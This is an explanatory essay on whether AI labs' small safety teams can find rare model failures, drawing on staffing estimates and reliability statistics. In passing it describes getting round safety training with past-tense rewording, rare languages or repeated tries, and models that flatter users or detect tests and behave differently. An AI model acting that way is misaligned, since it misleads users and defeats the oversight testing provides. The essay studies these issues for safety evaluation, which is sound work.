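# Can a few hundred safety researchers inside AI labs find the rare failures of their systems?

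## What is the long tail of AI failures, and what would covering it mean?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, test each model before release for answers that could hurt someone, such as wrong medical advice or working instructions for a weapon. The labs' own safety staff, whose main job is to study or reduce harm from the models, do much of this work. There are a few hundred of them across the leading labs, and they have limited time before each release. After release, the public uses the model in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

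ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). As of July 2025, it received 2.5 billion queries, or individual requests to the model, a day (Kumar, 2025, *ChatGPT now answers 2.5 billion queries a day*). Test sets usually contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI lab Anthropic. If a failure occurs once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it, while users sending 2.5 billion queries a day would encounter it about 2,500 times daily.

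How many such failures can a few hundred people find in advance? And would a larger and more mixed crowd find many more?

### Flaws, testers and the tail

A flaw is any property of an AI system that can lead to harm, whether an attacker exploits it or it appears in ordinary use. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit on purpose. Many flaws are not vulnerabilities because they are of no use to an attacker.

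A common failure is a chatbot recommending a book that does not exist when someone asks for reading on the history of their town. Regular users have a fair chance of running into this eventually. A rare failure might occur when a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a baby, writes in a language that was scarce in the training text, and states the baby's weight in pounds. The model treats the figure as kilograms and recommends more than double the correct dose. No part of that request is strange by itself, but the combination might occur a handful of times in many millions of conversations.

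A tester is anyone who searches a system for flaws, inside or outside the company that made it. An outside researcher is a tester whom the lab does not employ, such as an academic, a professional evaluator or a user who noticed something odd. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that its main advantage over a fixed list of questions is that a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaw reports that meet set rules.

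The long tail of AI failures is the large number of flaws that are each rarely triggered but together account for much of the risk. If someone ranked all of a model's flaws from most to least often triggered, the curve would presumably drop steeply and then stay low for a very long way. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of a self-driving car that is safe on 99% of its trips. A human driver still has to step in on one trip in a hundred, and since nobody knows which trip, someone has to sit behind the wheel on all of them, so the nearly finished car delivers very little of what people wanted from it. The essay makes the strong claim that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails.

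One objection is that the big technology companies ship enormously complicated software with bugs, fix problems as they come up, and still produce something useful. A commenter replying under *What's Hard About Long Tails?* accepts this but argues that such software is full of bugs because it does not need to be highly reliable, and that if even one bug in a hundred killed somebody, lawsuits would have finished those companies years ago. How much a lab needs to cover a language model's tail therefore depends largely on which failures are in it. If they are mostly invented book titles, the lab can leave users to find them.

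### Why a language model is unlike ordinary software

A payroll program, by comparison, accepts a few kinds of input, gives the same output for the same input, and has a written description of what it should do. A tester can run it and check the results against that description.

Users can type anything into a chatbot, in any language, and keep adding messages. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the diversity of possible uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure. Their examples are simple. Researchers got past some models' safety training by rewording a harmful request in the past tense, and safeguards sometimes fail when the user writes in a language uncommon in the training data.

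The output also varies from run to run, because the model picks its words partly by chance. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that an answer to it shows a particular bad behaviour. They found many queries for which this chance was above zero but under one in a hundred. These included attempts to get round a model's safety rules that seemed to have failed because the model refused nearly every time, but that sometimes produced useful instructions after enough repetitions. A tester who tries a query once and gets a refusal therefore learns rather little about it.

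Labs also have no complete specification of what their systems should do. They train a model towards a mathematical target, such as predicting the next word, but want a helpful and accurate product. Bengio and colleagues describe the two aims as only partly aligned. Without a correct answer for every possible request, testers can disagree about whether a given answer is a bug at all. For example, they may disagree about whether a chatbot's flattery is a flaw, or how much of it is too much. Longpre and Appel propose a partial remedy in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They want each flaw report to name the policy that the behaviour violates and, for bad outputs, to state how often these appear for relevant prompts. That should settle many arguments, though only where a policy already exists.

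AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can fix a payroll error by changing a line of code, but a lab usually changes a model's behaviour by training it further, which adjusts many internal connections at once and can have side effects that are hard to see. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as the more reliable versions on standard tests, so those tests would not have revealed the new flaw. Because changes can have such side effects, results from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

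A model can also pass a test it would otherwise fail if it detects the test and behaves differently, a problem with no real counterpart in payroll. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage is the share of existing flaws that testing has found. It can count every flaw equally, or weight each by how often users meet it or by how much harm it does when it occurs. These measures can give very different results for the same testing. In an invented example, a chatbot has five flaws, each with a number of harm points, and a test campaign found three of the flaws.

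| Flaw | Times users meet it, per million conversations | Harm each time, in points | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a book that does not exist | 940 | 2 | Yes |
| Gets a date wrong in a travel plan | 45 | 3 | Yes |
| Confirms a frightened user's false belief about a drug | 10 | 25 | Yes |
| Doubles a baby's dose by confusing pounds and kilograms | 4 | 70 | No |
| Gives working weapon instructions after an odd series of requests | 1 | 900 | No |
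| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 of 5 |

Coverage is 60% by number of flaws and 3% by severity. It is 99.5% by how often users meet the flaws, since the three known flaws account for 995 of every 1,000 encounters. The lab could accurately announce the 99.5%, and a critic could accurately publish the 3%. A different team of weapons specialists who found only the last flaw would have coverage of 20% by number, 0.1% by encounters and 90% by severity.

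These flaws are a small example of the long tail. Multiplying each flaw's frequency by its harm shows that the three rarest cause about 42% of the total harm, though they make up only 1.5% of the encounters.

Real testers can fill in rows of such a table only for the flaws they have found, so they don't know the total. This is why Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, because bugs frequently escape detection, especially when the team has little access or few resources. The count also depends on what testers treat as a single flaw. If the past-tense trick works on a thousand different forbidden requests, a tester could log one flaw or a thousand, and coverage by number would change. The severity scores are a matter of judgment too. Somebody had to decide that one set of weapon instructions is as bad as 450 imaginary books,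 and many people would put the ratio far higher.

### Attacks and unintended consequences

The frequency column is reliable only if users stumble on flaws by accident, at a steady rate. That is roughly true for four of the rows, but some people will go looking for the weapon instructions, and anyone who finds the odd series of requests can repeat it at will or post it online. A flaw that came up once in a million conversations during testing could come up thousands of times the following week.

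Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the same distinction between users who accidentally come across inputs the developers never considered and users who deliberately search for harmful ones, perhaps with more resources than the developers spent. It adds that once catastrophic behaviour becomes extremely rare, a red team may need too much computing power to find even one input that triggers it.

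Testers can imitate attackers, which helps the defence. A red team knows roughly what an attacker wants and can recognise a successful attack. But an attacker needs only one way in, so a team that has closed nine of ten routes may have done little more than delay the attack.

Nobody is searching for flaws in cases of unintended consequences. The parent with the feverish baby just wants a number and may never learn that it was wrong, in which case the lab gets no report. Bengio and colleagues class such cases as malfunctions, separate from malicious use, and cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. To find this kind of flaw in advance, a tester has to imagine in some detail the circumstances of one ordinary person among a great many.

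Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* discusses a paper in which Anthropic researchers ask whether advanced systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving as a "hot mess", with no consistent objective behind their errors. The researchers lean towards the second explanation. If they are right, one failure offers few clues to where the next will occur. The commentary, however, treats the claim as needing closer scrutiny before it shapes policy.

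### Two views of who can find the flaws

The case for expert staff is that the most damaging outcomes form a fairly short list, which specialists can work through with access that no outsider has. Labs know what data went into a model, what went wrong during its development and how it scored on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues add that labs also have more capable models than any the public can use. Staff can also predict rare failures they haven't seen. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each of 900 queries was to elicit a harmful answer, then used the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest among 90,000 queries. In their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. An outsider who only sees whether each answer was harmful would find that hard to match. Staff can act on such a forecast before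 the model is released.

Those who favour many varied outsiders can point out that the same forecast assumes test queries resemble the ones users will later send. If nobody on the staff would think to ask a certain kind of question, there is no small sample to project from, and more staff of similar background may not supply one. Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's membership affects which risks it finds, and teams from outside the companies can produce distinct insights even with poorer access. Longpre and Appel count thousands of independent researchers who could help find and fix flaws faster, and they expect developers to miss important flaws without regular reports from users. They also stress that a flaw in one company's system is often present in similar systems elsewhere. An outsider is free to try the same request on all of them and warn every company affected.

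## How many safety researchers work inside the labs, and what advantages do they have?

Estimates of the labs' safety staff vary widely. For OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, they run from 15 people to about 200.

### Counting the staff

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries 300 or 400 people. She based this on what she called a rough estimate of staffing. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an online summary of the column, gives her count as about 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or 3.4%. That figure is second-hand, and Mentat notes that the column doesn't define "safety role". Mentat also mentions reports of two or three safety staff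 at xAI and roughly 200 at OpenAI, so the 3.4% average describes neither company well.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives much lower numbers for the labs. McAleese tried to list every organisation worldwide doing technical AI safety research, and found 67 active ones with about 600 full-time workers in total. He counted about 500 more people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Of the technical workers, 40 were at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The British government's AI Security Institute had 50, more than any of these companies. If those numbers are right, about 85% of the world's full-time technical safety researchers worked outside these four labs.

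McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and its published work, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. For the labs, he counted teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He concedes that this could miss many staff who work on safety part of the time. His count would exclude an engineer who spends two days a week training a model to refuse dangerous requests, while a broader count might include her as one person. Mentat also points out that alignment research (work on getting models to do what people intend), red teaming, policy and policing users are different jobs. Someone who includes all of them could plausibly count 200 people at OpenAI without contradicting McAleese's 15.

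Several readers told McAleese that his lab figures looked low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that his new estimates for past years were consistently higher than his 2022 ones, as if he kept finding people who had already been in the field for years. If that pattern still holds, the reader suggested, the current total is too low by 50 to 100%. The same correction would raise the count for Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI from 85 to roughly 130 to 170. McAleese replied that some of the revision came from adding more organisations and from his new model, which gives each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010.

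He may have counted too many people elsewhere. An employee of an institute listed as having 25 people commented on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimating that only about a quarter of the institute's work was relevant. The employee also complained that the lists treated the labs inconsistently. For example, the non-technical list has ten people each for OpenAI and DeepMind but no entry for Anthropic.

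These counts also go out of date quickly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's total staff at more than 5,000 in November 2026. Safety staff may have grown too, but perhaps more slowly than other staff. In McAleese's model, the technical safety field grows by 21% a year, and a commenter estimated that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30 to 40%. At those rates, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would fall by between a fifth and a third in three years.

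Anthropic is unlikely to be short of money to hire more safety researchers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares showed more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and revenue of $6.6 million per employee. Either qualified people are scarce or the company prefers to spend the money on something else, such as the computing power it has promised to buy.

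### What the labs publish

Published research is another clue to how much effort the labs put into safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model judge from each title how likely the work was to be about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell markedly at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for caution of the three.

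Finke doubts that this is good evidence of the labs' real priorities, and the uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. One reader pointed out that Finke's program had missed a separate website where Anthropic puts many safety posts, an omission that would make Anthropic look less interested in safety than it is. Another objected that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. That would make every lab look more interested in safety than it is, and outsiders can't correct for this well because they don't know how much unpublished research there is.

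*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight, and compared the output of five AI companies with that of six universities. The companies' research was increasingly about alignment and testing, which mostly happen before release. Companies may study conversations with released models, like the parent's question about fever medicine in the previous section, without publishing the results, but their papers suggest that most of their research effort goes elsewhere.

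### How much of the staff looks for new flaws

Some safety staff study how models behave and how to train them better. Others test each new model before release and write the safety reports that accompany a launch. Others monitor live use for fraud, hacking or attempts to build weapons, and close the accounts responsible. In a small team, one person may do all of this within a month.

Much of this work matters for safety but doesn't uncover unknown flaws. A researcher who invents a better training method may prevent many failures without seeing any of them. People who monitor misuse mostly look for known kinds of abuse, although they sometimes discover a new kind in an unusual case. People who write safety reports record what their colleagues have found.

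McAleese's list gives a rough idea of the division. He files Anthropic's 40 people under interpretability. He files only the AI Security Institute and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, under evaluations, meaning tests of what models can and will do. These three have 100 people between them, and none is a lab. Each label covers a whole organisation, so Anthropic's 40 may include some testers, but far fewer than 40 of them look for flaws.

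Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until he resigned in February 2026, did a similar mix of work. According to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), it included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, research on models that flatter their users, and a study of 1.5 million real conversations. Only the study of conversations was plainly a search through ordinary use.

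Launch reports can occupy a senior person for years. David Robinson oversaw the reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had worked there for three and a half years, so if he oversaw reports the whole time, he averaged one every three and a half months.

A hypothetical lab with 100 safety staff might have 20 who test new models, with six weeks for each model before launch. That gives them 600 working days in total. If they tested 40 subjects in 50 languages by hand, they would have a little under two and a half hours for each combination. The question about the baby's dose would be one of many possible questions in one of those sessions, and the tester would have to think of stating the weight in pounds.

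### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

Even so, an insider may accomplish far more in two and a half hours than an outsider could. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request but complies once in 10,000 tries. Someone who can only send messages and read the answers would have to repeat the request about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. A member of staff can use the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. With these she can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. She can also search for small changes of wording that raise this chance. But she has to choose which harmful answer to look for, so the method won't help with one she hasn't thought of.

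A safety researcher inside a lab can use what she knows about a model's training data to decide where to look for failures. If the data includes very little medical writing in some language, she can start with medical questions in that language. An outsider might try the same questions by luck, or because she speaks the language.

Researchers inside the labs also have records of what users really ask. In the previous section's invented table, the dosing error came up four times in every million conversations, so a sample of 1.5 million, the size of Anthropic's study, would contain about six cases. It would also be more likely than not to include the weapon instructions, which came up once in a million. But somebody still has to recognise the error among 1.5 million mostly harmless conversations, and a wrong dose looks much like a right one. Public conversations with a new model also become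 available only after its release, so before then staff have to rely on records from older models, which may have failed in different ways.

Insiders can also repair what they find. An outside researcher who discovers the dosing error can report it to the company and wait, but an employee can add examples to the next round of training, build a filter that catches the error, or argue for postponing the launch. OpenAI reorganised its staff in 2026 partly to make this easier. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (Miao [苗], 2026), a Chinese article about upheaval in the labs' safety teams, reports that OpenAI's teams now answer to a vice-president for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said this would involve them earlier and more directly in decisions about models and releases. The vice-president they report to therefore also has research goals to meet.

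A strong argument for using insiders is that they can keep dangerous findings secret. If a tester discovers a series of requests that gets working weapon instructions out of a chatbot, each additional person who learns of it could leak it, and the same requests may work on other companies' models. A lab can keep the discovery within a small team until it has a fix. It can also discipline employees who talk, which would be hard to do with a crowd of volunteers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The threat of dismissal discourages employees from revealing embarrassing details as well as dangerous ones, so an employee who thinks her company is neglecting a flaw has good reason not to discuss it outside the company.

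Experience with a family of models helps too. A researcher who remembers that a repair made an earlier version worse at arithmetic will know to check arithmetic after the next repair. Much of this knowledge probably never gets into a report, because nobody thought it worth writing down.

Perhaps a few hundred people are enough, if they are the right ones. In the discussion under McAleese's post, one participant compared AI safety with other hard technical projects, citing ChatGPT's estimates of about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The participant concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major problem. Another replied that having too few people is much worse than having too many.

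Both projects were several times larger than the labs' safety staff by any of the estimates above. They also had an end point. The genome researchers knew roughly how long the genome was and could work out how much remained, whereas testers of a language model don't know how many flaws it has.

### Shared assumptions, deadlines and departures

Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. People who took a job because they fear a catastrophe are likely to look hard for signs of one, which is in some ways an advantage. But they may also test for weapons and rogue behaviour first, and get to children's medicine late or not at all. That could well be the right order, judging by the severity of each failure,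 though it doesn't make the parent with the feverish baby any safer.

Staff also move between the labs. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling AI smarter than people, moved there in 2024, and Miao reports that Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy research team, later did the same. They brought valuable experience and presumably their testing habits too, so the two companies' teams may overlook some of the same flaws and together cover less than you would expect from their combined headcount.

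Hiring more widely would help, and with more than 5,000 people, Anthropic can no longer be drawing on one small community. But former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A company spokesperson said it still puts safety at the centre of the systems it builds.

Launch dates limit what even a very good team can do. Miao quotes Chen acknowledging that OpenAI now trains models much faster and releases them much more often, and that coordinating safety work has become harder than ever. After leaving OpenAI, Robinson wrote in an essay in *The Atlantic* that its method of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work as rigorously as nuclear plants do. OpenAI answered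 that it continues to improve its safety measures.

Any lab, however careful, would have the periodic failures Robinson describes, but more time before release would reduce their number. In the invented lab above, six more weeks would double the time for each combination of subject and language.

Experienced people also keep leaving. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several researchers responsible for safeguards at leading labs had publicly quit within a week. The head of OpenAI's safety systems team left in July, the sixth senior safety figure to leave the company in two years by Miao's count. Joshua Achiam, who had done safety research there for nine years, left at about the same time. OpenAI had already broken up his team in February and moved its six members to research and product groups, where they could still use what they knew.

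Bot Mutiny reports that Robinson, after three and a half years, described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Fast hiring partly explains this, since most people at a company that keeps growing will be new. But a newcomer testing her first model has the same access to weights and records as Achiam had, and has not seen how the earlier models failed.

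## How does coverage grow as testers are added?

If a lab grows its testing team by a hundred people, the number of additional rare failures it finds will depend on how hard the remaining ones are to find and on whether the new testers look in the same places as the old ones.

### The chance of finding one flaw

The detection rate, p, is the chance that one tester finds a given flaw in one unit of effort, such as a day's work. The chance that she misses it is 1 − p. If n testers each put in a day, and one tester's luck has no bearing on another's, the chance that they all miss it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

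1 − (1 − p)^n

A team of 300 has a 95% chance of finding a flaw with p = 0.01, but only a 3% chance if p = 0.0001. Reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p testers, which is about 30,000 for the harder flaw. The table gives the chances for flaws at four levels of difficulty.

| Detection rate of the flaw | 30 testers | 300 testers | 3,000 testers | 30,000 testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
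| 0.001 | 3% | 26% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.00001 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| Average | 7% | 31% | 56% | 80% |

If a model has equal numbers of flaws at each level, the bottom row shows the percentage of its flaws that the team is expected to find. Every tenfold increase in team size adds about 25 percentage points. Raising coverage from 7% to 31% takes 270 more testers, and raising it from 56% to 80% takes 27,000 more.

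Coverage rises much faster when flaws are weighted by how often users encounter them. If users run into each flaw in proportion to how easily testers find it, the flaws found by 300 testers account for about 88% of encounters, and those found by 3,000 would account for 99%. A lab might reasonably decide not to hire the other 2,700 if it worries mainly about everyday complaints, but if it worries about weapon instructions, it has to consider how far down the table those are.

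A few skilled testers can match many unskilled ones. When p is very small, the chance of success is roughly n × p, so a specialist with p = 0.01 is about as likely to find a flaw as a hundred people with p = 0.0001. She may also spend 30 days on the model while each of them spends an evening. This is the mathematical case for a small expert team. But p differs from flaw to flaw, and a specialist in chemical weapons may be worse than a nurse at noticing a wrong dose of fever medicine.

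Even a good team holds far fewer conversations with a system than the public does. If 300 people each hold 100 conversations a day for 30 days, they hold 900,000 in total. A flaw that appears once in 100 million conversations has a 0.9% chance of coming up in that testing. If the public holds a billion conversations a day after release, the same flaw appears ten times a day on average.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates what a lab can conclude when a set of test prompts turns up no failures. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of missing the problem, so a clean result is good evidence that the rate is lower. For rarer harms, a clean result is much weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 are equally likely. After a clean run of 520 prompts, the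 size of a well-known public test set, they should still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of a given rate against a rate half as high if the higher rate is below about one in 70,000.

For Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, the value of red teaming depends on how well the procedure separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails, the failure is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would be for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds provides no evidence.

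### Why reliability grows only as fast as testing

A model has many flaws, and developers try to fix the ones they find. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, calculated how bad the remaining flaws can be in ordinary software. Their argument also applies to conversations with a chatbot.

Suppose conversations trigger a flaw at an average rate λ, and developers fix it for good the first time it appears. After t test conversations, the chance that the flaw is still there is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The flaw's contribution to the expected failure rate is its rate multiplied by the chance that it has survived:

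λe^(−λt)

If λ is large, testers have almost certainly seen the flaw and the developers have fixed it. If λ is tiny, the flaw is probably still there but hardly ever does anything. The worst case lies in between. The slope of the expression as λ changes is (1 − λt)e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. Putting that value back in gives a maximum of 1/(et). If there were N flaws to begin with, together they can contribute at most

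N/(et)

With 1,000 flaws and a million test conversations, the bound is one failure in about 2,700 conversations. Ten million test conversations lower it to one in 27,000. Guaranteed reliability therefore grows only in proportion to testing. Developers can use the bound without knowing how rare each flaw is, but they do need an estimate of the number of flaws.

The lab would need about 37 billion test conversations to guarantee that the same 1,000 flaws cause no more than one failure in 100 million conversations. The 300 people above would take more than 3,000 years to hold that many, while the public would take 37 days.

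The bound is a worst case, and real software could do much better, but often it doesn't. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball tried to explain why the recorded failure rate of IBM's mainframe operating systems fell only as k/t, where k is a constant, even though the chance that a single bug survives testing falls exponentially.

Their explanation is that bugs differ enormously in how often they cause failures. The common ones cause most of the early failures, and developers soon remove them. After t tests, most of the remaining failures come from bugs that appear about once in t tests. If testing continues ten times as long, developers will have removed most of those bugs too, and bugs ten times rarer will cause most of the failures. This pattern holds when there are about as many bugs at each level of rarity, as in the table above and, roughly, in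 the IBM records. Developers who want software to run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore have to test it for at least 10,000 hours. According to Brady and colleagues, software tested for that long will usually still fail more often than once every 10,000 hours.

In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derived a less pessimistic bound for failure rates that follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Earlier research had suggested that failure rates follow this distribution. Nobody has established which distribution a language model's flaws follow.

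*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) lists the assumptions behind the original bound: fixing one fault does not affect the others, the pattern of use stays the same, and developers notice every failure and correct it immediately. Language models fit these assumptions badly, because further training changes many behaviours together and a tester may read the wrong dose of fever medicine without realising it's wrong.

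A change in how people use a program can greatly raise the bound on its failure rate, even if the program itself stays the same. Bishop gives the example of a small program with two branches of equal length. If testers send 99% of their tests down one branch and 1% down the other, and users then divide evenly between the two, the bound rises 17-fold. If the testers instead divide their tests evenly, the bound stays the same even when users later favour one branch.

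A chatbot could be in a similar position if a lab tests it almost entirely in English but half its users write in other languages. Dividing the tests evenly between languages would help. But there is no list of all the kinds of conversation people might have with a chatbot, as there is for the branches of a program.

### What a different tester adds

In their own work as software developers, Brady and colleagues also saw that a debugging team improved a program rapidly but soon reached diminishing returns. Another tester who was then given the "tested" program often found several important bugs quite quickly.

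Their model accounts for this. A team that concentrates on one part of a program cleans up that part and leaves the rest as it was. Another tester has different habits and knowledge, so she is a new environment for the program, much as a new customer would be, and she starts on the steep part of the curve. Brady and colleagues therefore suggest that different test teams work in parallel instead of one after another, because each will find bugs more often. The teams will also find some of the same bugs, so working in parallel mainly saves time rather than labour.

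The formula for n testers assumes that everyone has the same chance p of finding a flaw and that their efforts are independent. Suppose instead that 300 insiders share a blind spot, so that p is zero for each of them on any flaw inside it. Ten outsiders with p = 0.01 would find each such flaw about 10% of the time, or about five flaws on average if there were 50. Ten more insiders would find none of the 50. For a flaw that insiders can see, with p = 0.01, adding those ten insiders would raise the chance of finding it from 95.1% to 95.6%.

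A detection rate of exactly zero is an extreme case. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) studies the more usual case, in which some flaws are merely harder than others for a given method to find. Suppose a method misses half of the flaws 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, so that one round misses 50% on average. Two rounds leave 1% of the easy half and 81% of the hard half, or 41% overall. If all the flaws were equally hard to find, two rounds would leave 25%. The difference arises because the flaws that survive the first round are mostly ones that this method is bad at finding.

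Now suppose another method is good at exactly the flaws that the original method tends to miss. One round of each leaves 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, of every kind of flaw. The general rule is that the share of flaws that methods A and B both miss equals

(average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the flaws that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. It will usually be positive for two teams with the same training and habits.

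Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the theory with an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters put eight faults from real projects into each of two simulated programs. They trained some students to look for faults by reading the code and others by running tests, and used the results of 27 readers and 36 testers. Only 15% of the readers missed one particular fault, compared with 94% of the testers. But 78% of the readers missed another fault, compared with 19% of the testers.

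From these individual results, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs would miss. Two readers would miss 24.4% of the faults and two testers 30.6%, but one of each would miss only 18.9%. The mixed pair would do better than two readers even though readers were better on average than testers, so the gain came entirely from mixing methods. The experiment was small, with student participants and only 16 faults, and no pairs worked together.

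Repeating a testing method can find more failures than switching to a much weaker one. When the methods are equally good, Littlewood and colleagues show that a team should divide its effort as evenly as possible among all of them. A lab with 300 people who test in much the same way would probably gain more from a few nurses, fraud investigators and speakers of less common languages than from the same number of testers like those it already has. Even ten thousand volunteers would be repeating one method if they all copied their attacks from the same web forum.

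### Estimating what nobody has found

Biologists who catch animals in a forest also want to know how many species they have missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces the mathematics of this problem to Fisher, Corbet and Williams, who used counts of rarely seen species to learn about unseen ones. Efron and Thisted later treated the words in Shakespeare's works as species to study the words he left unused. In both cases, the most useful clue is the number of species or words that have appeared only once.

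The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the number of flaws reported exactly once to estimate the chance that the next report describes a new flaw. Suppose testers send in 500 reports, and 120 flaws appear in exactly one report each. The estimate is then 120/500, or 24%. The reasoning treats a randomly chosen report as if it had arrived last. That report would have described a new flaw only if no other report described the same one, which is true of 120 of the 500.

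This estimate can be quite far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for its margin of error. With 500 reports, the formula guarantees only that the true chance is within about 23 percentage points of the estimate 95% of the time, or between 1% and 47%. With 50,000 reports, the margin shrinks to about 2.3 points. The guarantee covers every possible distribution of flaws, so the typical error is smaller.

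The 24% is the estimated chance that the next report will reveal a new flaw, not the share of flaws still unknown. A very large number of flaws could remain unknown if each is very rare. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for that number: the square of the number of flaws reported exactly once, divided by twice the number reported exactly twice. With 120 flaws reported once, if another 60 were reported twice, the minimum would be 120² / (2 × 60), or 120 unknown flaws.

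Like coverage by number, both estimates depend on what testers count as the same flaw. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows this using pieces of language-model output, which a program grouped by how many words they shared. When the program required a lot of overlap, almost every piece had its own group, and the estimated chance of something new stayed near 100%. With a looser rule, the same data gave totals of about 191 groups for one task and 550 for another.

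Meeting a situation once may not be enough either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to estimate how much of a machine-learning system's work will involve situations for which it has fewer than a chosen number of examples. If that number is two or more, questions about a baby's weight in pounds are such a situation for a chatbot that has handled only one.

Developers may want to use these estimates to decide when to stop testing. It's risky to recalculate the Good–Turing figure every evening and stop as soon as it looks good, because eventually it will look good by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bound that stays valid no matter when the developer stops.

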